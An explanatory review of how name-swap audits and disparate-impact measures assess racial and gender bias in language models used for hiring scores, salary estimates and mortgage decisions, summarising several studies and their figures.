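# From Biased Model Text to Unequal Outcomes: Testing Hiring and Lending Decisions Made by People with Language Models

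## What does a name-swap audit measure, and how does that differ from disparate impact?

A large language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to read documents and write about them. An employer can ask one to rate a résumé, and a bank can ask one to summarise a loan file. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) reports that many American workers now apply for jobs through AI screeners of some kind. Burrows once chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the law against discrimination at work. The text that models learn from contains its writers' prejudices, so researchers test whether the models treat applicants from different groups alike. They usually use a name-swap audit, or correspondence audit, submitting otherwise identical applications under names that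 signal different groups and comparing the responses.

A name-swap audit gives a clear answer to a narrow question about one model's response. An applicant's outcome depends on much more than that response, and the audit can completely miss disparate impact, a kind of unfairness that US discrimination law has long recognised.

### From application to outcome

When someone applies for a clerical job, the employer's software may pass the résumé to a language model, which returns a score from 1 to 5, a paragraph on the candidate's strengths and weaknesses, or both. A rule then determines who goes forward, such as everyone who scored 4 or better, or the twenty highest scorers. A recruiter reads the remaining files alongside the score or summary and picks some people to interview, a few of whom get an offer. A loan application can go through similar steps, with a credit score and a fraud check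 used alongside the language model, and end in approval or refusal. The whole sequence of steps, by software and by people, is a decision pipeline.

Suppose the model gives our candidate 4.1 under one name and 3.9 under another. With a cut-off at 4, the candidate goes forward only under the first name. With a cut-off at 3.5, the candidate goes forward under both, and the difference matters only if the recruiter can still see the scores. A recruiter who ranks people by score passes the bias on. One who rereads every file independently of the scores may reduce it, and one with a preference of their own may increase or reverse it. Interviews and reference checks come after that. Before the model scores anyone, the choice of where to advertise and the habit of hiring through friends affect who applies.

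The score gap is the average difference between groups in the ratings a model assigns. The selection gap is the percentage-point difference between groups in the share selected. The same score gap can correspond to selection gaps of different sizes.

### Where the method came from

Social scientists developed the name-swap audit to study human employers. Roger Jowell and Patricia Prescott-Clarke published a British version in 1970. American researchers more often sent pairs of actors, one Black or Hispanic and one white, to job interviews after training them to present themselves alike. Critics pointed out that no training could make two people identical in an employer's eyes. The actors also knew the study's purpose and could unintentionally slant their behaviour.

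Paper applicants avoid both problems. Two economists, Bertrand and Mullainathan, gave the method its modern form in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). In 2001 and 2002 they answered more than 1,300 help-wanted ads in Boston and Chicago Sunday papers for sales, clerical, administrative and customer-service jobs. They sent most employers four invented résumés, two stronger and two weaker. Within each pair, they randomly assigned a distinctively African-American name to one résumé and a distinctively white name to the other. They then recorded which résumés received callbacks.

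Résumés with white-sounding names received callbacks 9.65 per cent of the time and those with African-American-sounding names 6.45 per cent, with 2,435 résumés in each group. The gap of 3.2 percentage points was about as large as the increase expected from eight more years of experience. Most employers showed no preference, largely because 83 per cent of them called nobody, while 8.4 per cent favoured the white-sounding names and 3.5 per cent the African-American-sounding ones. A better résumé helped applicants with white-sounding names more, so the gap was wider among stronger candidates. The size of the gap therefore depends on which résumés an audit uses.

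Randomly assigning names to résumés lets an audit support a causal claim that a survey of real job-seekers could not. In a survey, white and Black applicants who look alike to the researcher may look different to the employer, who has seen the whole file. For any one résumé, *Y*(white) is the result it would get under a white-sounding name, 1 for a callback and 0 for none, and *Y*(Black) is the result it would get under a Black-sounding name. Nobody can observe both, because the employer sees the résumé only once. But random assignment makes the two halves of the sample match on average in everything except the name, so the difference between their callback rates estimates the average of *Y*(white) − *Y*(Black). The two halves did match closely on experience, at 7.86 and 7.83 years, and 72 per cent of the résumés in each half listed a college degree. With a language model, a researcher can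 submit the same file under both names and compare the answers directly, subject only to the randomness in the model's output.

A name-swap audit measures the effect of a name, and attributing that effect to race takes further argument. Bertrand and Mullainathan drew their names from Massachusetts birth records, asked people in public places in Chicago which race each name suggested, and dropped names that people misread, such as Maurice and Jerome. They also tested whether the names might be signalling social class by comparing callback rates with the education of mothers who had chosen each name, and found little relation. They acknowledged that some employers may not have noticed the names, that many African-Americans do not have a distinctively African-American name, and that the study measured callbacks rather than hiring.

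Nearly two decades later, Kline, Rose and Walters repeated the exercise in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), with enough applications to compare individual companies. They sent 83,643 applications to 11,114 entry-level jobs at 108 very large firms, aiming for four pairs per job, each with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively white name. Within thirty days, employers had contacted 25.1 per cent of the white-named applicants and 23.0 per cent of the Black-named ones, a gap of about 2.1 percentage points.

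Firms varied widely around that average, and the fifth that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black-named applicants lost. The average gap between men and women was close to zero, yet some firms clearly favoured men and others women. A pooled result of "no difference" can therefore hide real differences that cancel out, and a single average for a language model across many kinds of job can do the same. Kline and colleagues add that an audit of first contacts may miss bias that appears only later in hiring, or only among applicants with other levels of qualification.

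### Treatment and impact

Both experiments measure disparate treatment, which means treating a person differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. The motive doesn't matter, so an employer who dislikes Black applicants and one who guesses that they will be less productive both treat applicants differently by race.

Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. Two 2019 EEOC lawsuits that Kline and colleagues cite show how this differs from treating applicants unequally. In one, staff at an adult retail chain allegedly told a man that the company did not consider men for sales jobs. In the other, the agency alleged that a trucking firm's physical abilities test had a disparate impact on women. Swapping the names on the trucking applications would not have revealed any such impact, because every applicant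 took the same test.

The usual first measure of impact is the impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. Imagine an employer with 200 male and 100 female applicants, whose software advances anyone with at least five years' experience. Suppose 120 of the men have it and 42 of the women:

- men: 120 ÷ 200 = 60 per cent
- women: 42 ÷ 100 = 42 per cent
- impact ratio: 42 ÷ 60 = 0.70

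The four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, treats a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of adverse impact. This employer's ratio is below that, so it needs to justify its five-year experience requirement, but the ratio alone does not mean it has broken the law. According to Burrows, the question for any screening device under the Civil Rights Act is "does it actually measure what the job requires?" If the work does require five years' experience, the employer has a defence.

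A ratio above 0.80 does not rule out discrimination either. If we apply the rule to the two field experiments, the Boston and Chicago callbacks fail with a ratio of 0.67, while the contacts from the 108 large firms pass with 0.92. Yet Kline and colleagues identified 23 of those firms as discriminating against Black applicants, using a method that holds the expected share of false accusations to 5 per cent. In a small pool, the rule can also easily fail an employer by chance. If an employer hires five of ten men and four of ten women, hiring one fewer woman would lower the ratio from 0.80 to 0.60.

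The rule's official standing is also in doubt. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) declared in June that the EEOC guidelines behind it rest on an unconstitutional reading of the statute. Employers can still face liability for disparate impact, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's client note *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The ratio remains a useful calculation whatever happens to the guidelines.

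### Why the two can disagree

In the example above, a name-swap audit would find no difference. The software uses only years of experience, so putting a man's name on a woman's file doesn't change the result, even though the impact ratio is 0.70.

A rule can also openly discriminate against women without the impact ratio showing any disparity. Suppose 120 of the 200 men still have at least five years' experience, but 75 of the 100 women now have at least five years and 60 of those have at least six. If the software requires five years for men and six for women, it advances 60 per cent of each group, and the impact ratio is 1.00. With men's names on the women's files, 75 would advance instead of 60. The other 15 women are rejected only because the rule requires more experience of women.

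The audit holds qualifications fixed and isolates the response to a name. The impact ratio compares the people who actually applied, who differ in their records, their numbers and how they came to apply. If the first employer advertises more widely, for example, another 50 women might apply, six of them with the five years. The number of women who get through would rise from 42 to 48, but their selection rate would fall to 32 per cent and the ratio to 0.53, even though the software had not changed.

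In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) took both measurements on one set of real applicants. Through a public records request, they obtained applications for teaching posts in a large Texas school district and kept the 801 that included both a résumé and a video interview. They then had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 give each candidate a hiring score from 1 to 5. (As far as they knew, the district did not use language models in hiring.) When they counted only a 5 as selection, Black and Hispanic applicants were selected at higher rates than white applicants. When a 4 was enough, white applicants were selected at higher rates. When a 3 was enough, the rates were nearly equal. With so few applicants, the ratios between the groups' selection rates were imprecise at the higher cut-offs, but even precise ratios would not have shown whether the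 model favoured one group or that group simply had stronger candidates.

To separate those explanations, they made eight versions of every file, one for each combination of four racial groups and two genders, changing names, pronouns and other cues, and had the model score them again. This time it rated the Black, Hispanic and Asian versions moderately higher than the white ones, and the female versions moderately higher than the male. So at a cut-off of 4, someone who read the impact ratio correctly would have worried about Black applicants, while someone who read the name-swap results correctly would have worried about white ones.

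A model that is never given names will pass a name-swap audit by construction, but hiding names may do little to reduce disparate impact. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and similar cues from the real applications, the impact ratios barely changed. In *Supplemental Material for “Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities”*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues also report that a simple statistical model could predict race and gender about as well from the redacted files as from the full ones. A past job held mostly by women, or a dialect in an interview transcript, can reveal a candidate's gender or race. Such information is called a proxy because it reveals or correlates with a protected trait without being one itself.

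For this reason Gaebler and colleagues call the name swap "typically a conservative measure of disparate impact", meaning that it tends to understate the problem. It can also overstate it, as with the employer who required six years of experience from women, where the name effect was large but there was no impact gap. A more basic limit is that holding qualifications fixed means assuming they are the right ones, which the two sides in a disparate-impact case usually dispute.

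### Being turned down and being described badly

Much research on biased language models has looked at how the models describe people rather than at who gets callbacks, job offers or loans. In *Characteristics of Harmful Text*, a paper from the AI company DeepMind, Rauh, Mellor and colleagues (2022) distinguish representational harm from allocational harm. Representational harm is describing someone in a demeaning, stereotyped or unfair way because of their identity. Allocational harm is an inequitable distribution of resources or opportunities, such as jobs or loans. They reviewed seventeen benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, and found none that measured allocation directly.

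Demeaning description is a harm in itself, and Rauh and colleagues note that it often lies upstream of unequal allocation, though it need not lead to it. Suppose a model describes candidates with women's names as "warm" and those with men's names as "decisive", but gives both the same score. If the software sorts by score and nobody reads the descriptions, the stereotype doesn't affect the decision. Even if a recruiter reads them, the women may not lose interviews, because there may be enough places for everyone or the recruiter may want someone warm. Allocation can also be unequal without demeaning description. A model can write the same courteous summary under both names but score one 4.1 and the other 3.9, so that with a cut-off of 4 only the first gets an interview.

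## What have name-swap audits of language models found in hiring?

When researchers swap the names on résumés and have a language model judge them, they usually find a gap, though usually a small one, and the favoured group varies between studies. A widely reported 2024 audit found that résumé-search software favoured white and male names. Most audits of chat models since then have found small advantages for women. On race, some found that models favoured Black candidates over white ones, and others found the reverse. The largest comparison of models, from June 2026, found that the oldest model favoured white and male names and that most of the newer ones leaned slightly the other way. But when researchers asked models for salaries in a November 2026 audit, the models suggested higher pay for men.

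### Résumé search and the 85 per cent figure

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, studied résumé search using embedding models, which don't write text. An embedding model converts a text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar content get similar lists. To find candidates for a job, the software converts the job description and every résumé, then returns the résumés whose lists are most similar to the job description's.

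They ran three such models on 554 public résumés and 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, from chief executive to schoolteacher. They put a first name associated with Black men, Black women, white men or white women at the top of each résumé. The surname was always Williams, which is held by about as many Black Americans as white Americans. For each model and occupation, they took the 10 per cent of résumés closest to each job description and tested whether Black and white names appeared equally often among them.

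Three models and nine occupations make 27 tests. The models significantly favoured white names in 85.1 per cent of these tests, or about 23, and Black names in 8.6 per cent. These percentages do not show how large the advantage was, because a test in which white names took 60 per cent of the selected places counts the same as one in which they took 95 per cent. The trade publication HR Dive reported that the tools favoured white-associated names "85% of the time", which wrongly suggests that a white applicant would beat an identical Black applicant 85 times in 100.

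Wilson and Caliskan also found that male names were favoured in 51.9 per cent of the gender tests and female names in 11.1 per cent, with no significant difference in the rest. When they compared white men's names with Black men's, the white men's names were favoured in all 27 tests.

The race result also depended on how common the names were. In the main experiment, the white names appeared about five and a half times as often as the Black names in a huge collection of text, roughly in line with the sizes of the two populations. When Wilson and Caliskan repeated the tests with white names that were as rare as the Black ones, Black names had the advantage in 51.9 per cent of tests and white names in 22.2 per cent. The first set of names is probably closer to what an employer would see, since white Americans tend to have names that are more common in text. But the reversal means that the 85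 per cent figure mixes the effect of race with that of a name's familiarity. A retrieval audit, *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026), has a similar problem, because the names that its software splits into several pieces are mostly Asian, Black and Hispanic.

The three were the leading open-source models in April 2024, so the findings are about software more than two years old. The findings also concern search, whereas chat models that score or choose candidates have behaved differently.

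### Scores for teachers and entry-level workers

In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) found that chat models slightly favoured women and non-white candidates for teaching jobs in Texas. This is the published version of the audit built on 801 real applications, and it covers eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, up from eight in the first version. The researchers gave each version of an application one of twenty full names for the relevant group, taken from North Carolina's voter records. They also asked the models to state each candidate's race and gender, and most answers matched the intended identity.

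They then calculated how the score gaps would affect hiring if an employer hired everyone above a given score. The shares hired differed between groups by a few percentage points, with the largest differences at the highest cut-offs. The racial gaps were smaller in Mistral's models than in the others. They tried variations only on GPT-3.5, where the general pattern held when they reworded the instructions, left out the interviews, or moved the job to a mostly white school district in West Virginia.

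An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, invented their applicants. They generated about 361,000 résumés for twenty entry-level jobs, drawing the work history, education and skills at random from real-world distributions, and gave each résumé a name that signalled race and gender. GPT-3.5 scored each one from 0 to 100. Compared with white men, the average scores were:

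- Black women: 0.38 points higher
- white women: 0.22 points higher
- Black men: 0.30 points lower

An audit that compared Black and white candidates without separating men from women would have found a difference of only 0.07 points here, because the advantage for Black women nearly cancelled the penalty for Black men. The teaching audit estimated one effect for race and one for gender, so it could have missed a penalty that fell only on Black men.

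An average gap of a third of a point out of 100 can still affect who advances. GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five, so the gap probably means that most candidates lost nothing and a few lost five points. If an employer advanced everyone who scored 80 or more, about 35 per cent of candidates would pass. Compared with similar white men, Black women would be 1.7 percentage points more likely to pass, white women 1.4 points more likely, and Black men 1.4 points less likely.

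An and colleagues later extended the audit to four more models: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) reports that all five models scored women higher, and most scored Black men lower than white men.

### One test for fourteen models

These audits used different résumés, jobs and questions, so their results might differ because of the models or because of the materials. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave the same materials to fourteen models from eight developers, released between May 2023 and April 2026.

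Gao and colleagues started from 6,006 real US postings for entry-level jobs, sampled so that the employers resembled those in the field experiment by Kline and colleagues. For each posting they built four pairs of candidates, 24,024 pairs in all. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in whether their name was distinctively white or distinctively Black. The model saw one candidate at a time, along with the employer's name, the job title, the place and the date. The researchers instructed it to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone screen, the short first call with an applicant. They set the model to give its most probable answer each time.

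GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model, answered yes for about 91 per cent of candidates. In most pairs both candidates got the same answer, and such pairs raise or lower the two groups' callback rates equally. Only the discordant pairs, in which one candidate got a yes and the other a no, can produce a gap. There were 1,396 of them. The white-named candidate got the yes in 953 and the Black-named candidate in 443, which gives the gap directly:

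(953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

McNemar's test checks whether a split like this could easily arise by chance. If neither group had an advantage, each discordant pair would be like a coin toss, and the 1,396 pairs would divide into about 698 each way. With *b* for the pairs that went to the white-named candidate and *c* for those that went to the Black-named one, the test statistic is:

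χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² ÷ (*b* + *c*) = (510 − 1)² ÷ 1,396 ≈ 186

Subtracting 1 corrects slightly for approximating whole-number counts with a smooth curve. Chance alone would push the statistic above 3.84 only one time in twenty, so a value of 186 is very unlikely to arise by chance. The statistic depends on the number of discordant pairs as well as how they split. A 10 to 4 split is more lopsided than 953 to 443, but its statistic is only (6 − 1)² ÷ 14, or about 1.8, which chance could easily produce.

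The test assumes that every pair is independent, but each posting is used for four pairs, and a model may respond to those pairs similarly. Gao and colleagues also recalculated the gap 2,000 times, each time on a new random draw of whole postings. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 95 per cent of the results fell between 1.82 and 2.43 points.

The table lists the models roughly from oldest to newest, with gaps in percentage points. Positive gaps favour white or male names, and negative gaps favour Black or female names. A dagger marks a gap whose 95 per cent interval includes zero. The gender gaps come from a separate comparison of 48,048 pairs per model, which has no result for Grok.

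| Model | Callback rate in race test (%) | Only white-named candidate advanced | Only Black-named candidate advanced | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91 | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25 | 1,099 | 1,183 | −0.35† | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48 | 381 | 527 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42 | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52 | 428 | 467 | −0.16† | −0.53 |
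| Gemini-2.5-flash | 40 | 926 | 1,016 | −0.37 | −0.03† |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13 | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16† | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44 | 985 | 1,234 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46 | 404 | 571 | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 58 | 786 | 881 | −0.40 | – |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49 | 543 | 792 | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78 | 871 | 904 | −0.14† | +0.11† |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53 | 193 | 354 | −0.67 | −0.18 |
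| GLM-5.1 | 65 | 511 | 895 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

None of the thirteen newer models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, though the results for Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast are no longer significant after a standard correction for running fourteen tests. Ten of the twelve newer models with gender results favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear gap by race or gender.

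Gao and colleagues note that GPT-3.5-turbo's race gap is larger than the 1.6 points that Kline and colleagues found among human employers after adjusting for employer and occupation. (The unadjusted human gap was 2.1 points.) In relative terms, however, the employers' gap was larger, because they contacted far fewer applicants. Their impact ratio was 0.92, while that of GPT-3.5-turbo, which advanced nearly everyone, works out at about 0.98.

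The largest relative disparity in the table is Claude 3 Haiku's on gender. Its callback rate was 25 per cent and its gap 5.8 points, so it advanced roughly 28 per cent of the women and 22 per cent of the men. Men's impact ratio was therefore about 0.79, just under the four-fifths threshold.

Names can affect many individual answers even when the overall gap is small. GPT-oss-120b gave different answers to the two candidates in 2,803 pairs, about 12 per cent of the total and twice as many as GPT-3.5-turbo. These differences favoured each race almost equally often (1,382 to 1,421), so the race gap was close to zero. An applicant to an employer using that model could still have lost a phone screen because of their name. Some of the differences may be noise, since even at this setting a model can give different answers to the same request, and Gao and colleagues did not measure how often that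 happened. This model's results also need some caution because it advanced 13 per cent of candidates in the race comparison and 45 per cent in the gender comparison, a discrepancy that the paper does not explain.

### Did newer models reverse the bias?

When candidates' materials were identical, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white and male candidates, but none of the later models tested did so significantly. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal across model generations, but GPT-3.5-turbo is the only model in the older generation.

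Other audits of GPT-3.5 had different results. Gaebler and colleagues found that it rated women and minority candidates slightly higher, and An and colleagues found that it favoured women and penalised only Black men. These results can't all describe a fixed trait of GPT-3.5. The versions may have differed, since the teaching audit ended up using a January 2024 release and Gao and colleagues date theirs to May 2023. The tasks also differed. In one audit the model rated long files from experienced teachers, in another it scored short invented résumés, and in the third it gave one-word answers about entry-level applicants. The teaching audit also included other models from 2023, such as Claude 2, and already found a small general advantage for women and non-white candidates. So the change from 2023 to 2024 may be less sharp than the table suggests.

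The newer models don't show a steady trend either. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers first overcorrected and then moved towards neutrality, and the race gap in OpenAI's smaller models fits that account, going from +2.12 to −0.61 to −0.14 points. But the newest model in the study, GLM-5.1 from the Chinese developer Zhipu, has the second-largest gap in favour of Black names. Between Claude 3 Haiku and Claude Haiku 4.5, the gender gap shrank from 5.80 to 0.41 points, but the race gap grew.

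After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers adjust how it answers, partly to reduce prejudice. Gao and colleagues think this stage, called post-training, may have pushed models towards both minority and female candidates. They point to a correlation between the race and gender gaps, but it is only about 0.3 across the thirteen models with both results, and close to zero without GPT-3.5-turbo.

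Gaebler and colleagues also suspect post-training, and An and colleagues list it among the possible causes, but none of the three teams tested the idea. A test would compare the same model before and after post-training. Other explanations are possible. For example, Gao and colleagues took their test names from two famous discrimination studies, and newer models may have learned from text about those studies.

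Other audits also suggest that gaps are generally small and vary by model. *JobFair* (Wang and Wu, 2024) found that seven of ten models were significantly biased against men in at least one industry, and that the bias was worst in healthcare. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) found less gender and race bias in recent models, but bias linked to candidates' educational background persisted, which a name swap would not detect. *FAIRE* (2025) found some racial gap in every model, but GPT-4o favoured Asian candidates while Llama 3.3 70B marked them down most. That Llama model has almost no gap in the table above, which compares only Black and white names.

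Adding a name can also shift every group's score at once. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named résumés with a nameless copy and found that one Gemini model scored an underqualified candidate lower when the résumé had a Black, Hispanic or white name. Comparing names only with each other would have missed most of that effect.

*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports that Karvonen and Marks (2025) found gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates in favour of Black and female candidates when the test included realistic details about the job. In Vohra and Ravikiran's preregistered test of hiring, lending and medical triage, none of the 36 comparisons remained significant after statistical correction, according to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026). The form of the question, a rating or a ranking,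 mattered about as much as the names.

### Salary estimates favour men

An employer might ask a model for more than a yes-or-no answer about a phone screen. Keita and colleagues asked five models to estimate a salary, suggest suitable jobs and write a short recommendation for the same candidates. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, and DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral models. Most of the five were already old by November 2026, the date of the study.

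The study used 2,484 public résumés with no names on them and completed each in twelve versions, for two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, including Arab and Native American candidates, whom most audits leave out. The work history, education and skills stayed the same, but the title, pronouns and some descriptive wording changed along with the name. For example, a woman's résumé might belong to "Mrs. Emily Walker (she/her)", an "understanding" professional and "people manager", and the man's version to "Mr. Ryan Allen (he/him)", a "technical" professional and "technical lead". Each model judged every version twice, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert trained in fairness.

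All five models gave the male versions a higher average salary estimate in both roles, by 0.98 to 2.82 per cent. For GPT-4o-mini as an ordinary recruiter, the gap was $899 a year. Differences between racial groups were less consistent across models.

This result alone can't be attributed to gender, because an employer might reasonably pay a technical lead more than a people manager. To separate the effect of gender from that of the wording, Keita and colleagues took 300 of the résumés, in Black and white versions, and put the man's name, title and pronouns on the woman's wording, and the woman's on the man's. They ran this test on only four models because OpenAI had retired GPT-3.5.

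The male-coded wording raised the salary estimate by 1.0 to 2.9 per cent for every model in both roles. In the ordinary recruiter's role, the male name, title and pronouns alone raised it by 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek, but had no clear effect for GPT-4o-mini. In the senior expert's role, they had a clear effect only for Llama, of about 2 per cent. Where these gender signals had a clear effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the whole salary gap, so the main figures overstate what a plain name swap would find.

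Some of these models favoured women for phone screens. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.1 advanced women 2.12 points more often than men, yet the DeepSeek model in the salary study suggested higher pay for the same work under a man's name. An employer using such a model for both tasks might interview more women but offer them lower salaries. The results may differ because a salary estimate is partly a prediction of what people earn, and men earn more on average, while choosing whom to call involves no such prediction. Keita and colleagues did not test this explanation or any other, and their résumés and instructions differed from those in the phone-screen audit.

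### Invented applicants and no hires

No real person in these audits applied under the name that the model saw. Both An and colleagues and Gao and colleagues invented their candidates entirely. Wilson and Caliskan, and separately Keita and colleagues, added identities to the same public collection of résumés, which its uploader describes as examples from a commercial résumé-building site. Gaebler and colleagues had the most realistic material, genuine applications, but they also replaced the names and colleges.

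The audits also tested the model on its own, with no recruiter reading its answers, no other software in the process, and no limit on the number of places to fill. They therefore don't show whether people would have followed or overruled those answers, which other researchers have studied in experiments with human reviewers.

A callback in the audit by Gao and colleagues means that a model produced the word "yes", not that an employer contacted anyone. In An and colleagues' study, the probability of being hired is the probability of scoring at least 80. In their VoxDev article, they estimate that such gaps could affect about 820,000 white women and 150,000 Black men in the United States. These estimates depend on assuming that employers use these models for entry-level jobs, that they apply a cut-off much like the one in the study, and that nobody changes the result afterwards.

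GPT-3.5-turbo recommended a phone screen for about nine candidates in ten. An employer with 100 applicants and time for ten calls would have had about 90 recommended candidates to choose from. The person or system choosing among them would have had more influence than the model over who got a call.

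## What have the same audits found in lending?

Some audits of mortgage decisions have found much larger gaps than the hiring audits did, usually to the disadvantage of Black applicants. These gaps appear mainly when researchers state the applicant's race or the racial make-up of the neighbourhood. When only the name changed, one model gave Black applicants slightly worse terms and three others treated both groups alike. A model that approves everyone can still charge one group more for loans.

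### Stating race or only hinting at it

The most detailed audit is *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* by Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), whose August 2025 version covers eight models. The researchers took 1,000 real mortgage applications from 2022 from the records US lenders must disclose by law. These public records leave out credit scores, so they gave each application three different scores (640, 715 and 790) and labelled the applicant in each version once as Black and once as white, which made 6,000 applications per model. The model also saw the income, loan amount, property value, state and two standard measures of risk, the share of income that goes on debts and the loan as a share of the property's value. It had to approve or deny the loan and pick an interest rate between 3 and 10 per cent.

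GPT-4 Turbo, their main model, approved the Black versions 8.5 percentage points less often and gave them interest rates 35 basis points (0.35 percentage points) higher. In the table, a negative approval gap or a positive rate gap means Black applicants did worse. A dagger marks a gap that is not statistically significant.

| Model | White applicants approved (%) | Black applicants approved (%) | Approval gap (points) | Rate gap (basis points) |
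|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 74 | 42 | −31.9 | +47.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024) | 90 | 82 | −8.3 | +36.5 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 87 | 87 | +0.3† | +9.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | 96 | 87 | −8.5 | +35.2 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 97 | 96 | −1.1 | +19.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 84 | 74 | −9.8 | +23.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 100 | 100 | 0 | +6.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 99 | 99 | −0.3† | +23.7 |

All eight models gave Black applicants higher interest rates than white applicants, while the gaps in approval rates ranged from zero to 32 percentage points. Claude 3 Opus also often refused to answer. Given up to ten attempts per request, it answered nearly all those about white applicants but only 74 per cent of those about Black applicants. If a lender used the model, these refusals could delay Black applicants, whatever it eventually recommended.

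When Bowen and colleagues repeated the main experiment with GPT-4 Turbo three months later, the approval gap had grown to 13.5 percentage points and the rate gap to 44 basis points. In separate tests, Hispanic applicants also did worse than white applicants, though the gap was smaller than for Black applicants, and 70-year-olds did worse than 30-year-olds. The researchers found no significant gap between men and women.

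Lenders are unlikely to tell a model an applicant's race, but the model may well see a name and address. So the researchers ran two more tests on GPT-4 Turbo with no race stated. One used names that more than 80 per cent of people in a survey had read as Black or as white. The other named a city, either the one with the largest share of Black residents in the applicant's state or the one with the smallest. The gaps were much smaller:

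- **race stated:** 8.5 points fewer approvals, rates 35 basis points higher
- **name only:** 1.3 points fewer approvals, rates 10 basis points higher
- **city only:** no significant approval gap, rates 6 basis points higher

In some states, the city test gave the model little information about race. In Georgia it compared a city that is 92 per cent Black with one that is 10 per cent Black, but in Montana the shares were 1.2 and 0.6 per cent. A city can also affect a loan for reasons other than race, such as its local economy.

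### The 52-point figure

Bowen and colleagues translate the gaps into credit scores. They estimate that, averaged across the models, a Black applicant would need a score about 52 points higher than a white applicant's to have the same chance of approval, and about 22 points higher to get the same interest rate. For each model they divide the effect of race by the effect of one standard deviation in credit score, which in this experiment is 61 points, and multiply by 61. For GPT-4 Turbo's approvals:

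8.5 ÷ 4.3 × 61 ≈ 120 points

The 52-point average therefore covers very different models, from about zero for GPT-4 to 120 for GPT-4 Turbo. The formula behind it can also make a small gap look large. Claude 3 Sonnet's approval gap was only 1.1 points, but the formula gives roughly 75 points because credit scores barely affected its approvals. The 52-point average applies only when the model is told the applicant's race. When GPT-4 Turbo is given a name instead, its results work out to about 15 points for approval and 8 for the interest rate.

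The gaps were wider for riskier loans. At a credit score of 654, GPT-4 Turbo's estimated approval gap was 13.3 percentage points and its interest rate gap was 47 basis points. On the average loan in the data, $334,000, the higher rate would mean a Black borrower pays about $35,700 more interest over thirty years. In the Boston and Chicago field experiment, by contrast, the gap was wider among stronger candidates.

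The pattern in approvals may be partly a ceiling effect, because when a model approves nearly every strong application, the gap among those applications can only be small. In a logistic model, which allows for this ceiling, the approval gap no longer clearly widened with heavier debts or smaller deposits. The evidence is stronger for interest rates, which have no such ceiling.

### Could the higher rates reflect real risk?

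A lender might argue that race helps predict repayment beyond what the rest of the file shows. A name swap can't test that argument because it shows only whether the answer changed, not whether the prediction got better or worse. Bowen and colleagues therefore matched 1,000 approved loans from 2022 to records from Freddie Mac, a government-backed company that buys mortgages. Those records include real credit scores and show which borrowers later fell at least 30 days behind.

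Without being told anyone's race, GPT-4 Turbo suggested rates that tracked what lenders had actually charged. Its rates also predicted late payment better than the lenders' did, although that advantage disappeared once the researchers took credit scores into account. They then compared Black and white borrowers' rates before and after adjusting for credit score, debts and the size of the loan relative to the property:

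- **real lenders:** a gap of 15 basis points, falling to 3 after adjustment
- **GPT-4 Turbo, race withheld:** 30, falling to 6
- **GPT-4 Turbo, race stated:** 68, falling to 43

Only the last gap remained statistically significant after adjustment. The result for real lenders is consistent with *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024), which found that observable risk explains most of the racial gap in denials.

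Even when the model wasn't told borrowers' race, it gave Black borrowers higher rates on average, mostly because their credit scores differed. A name swap would not detect that kind of gap.

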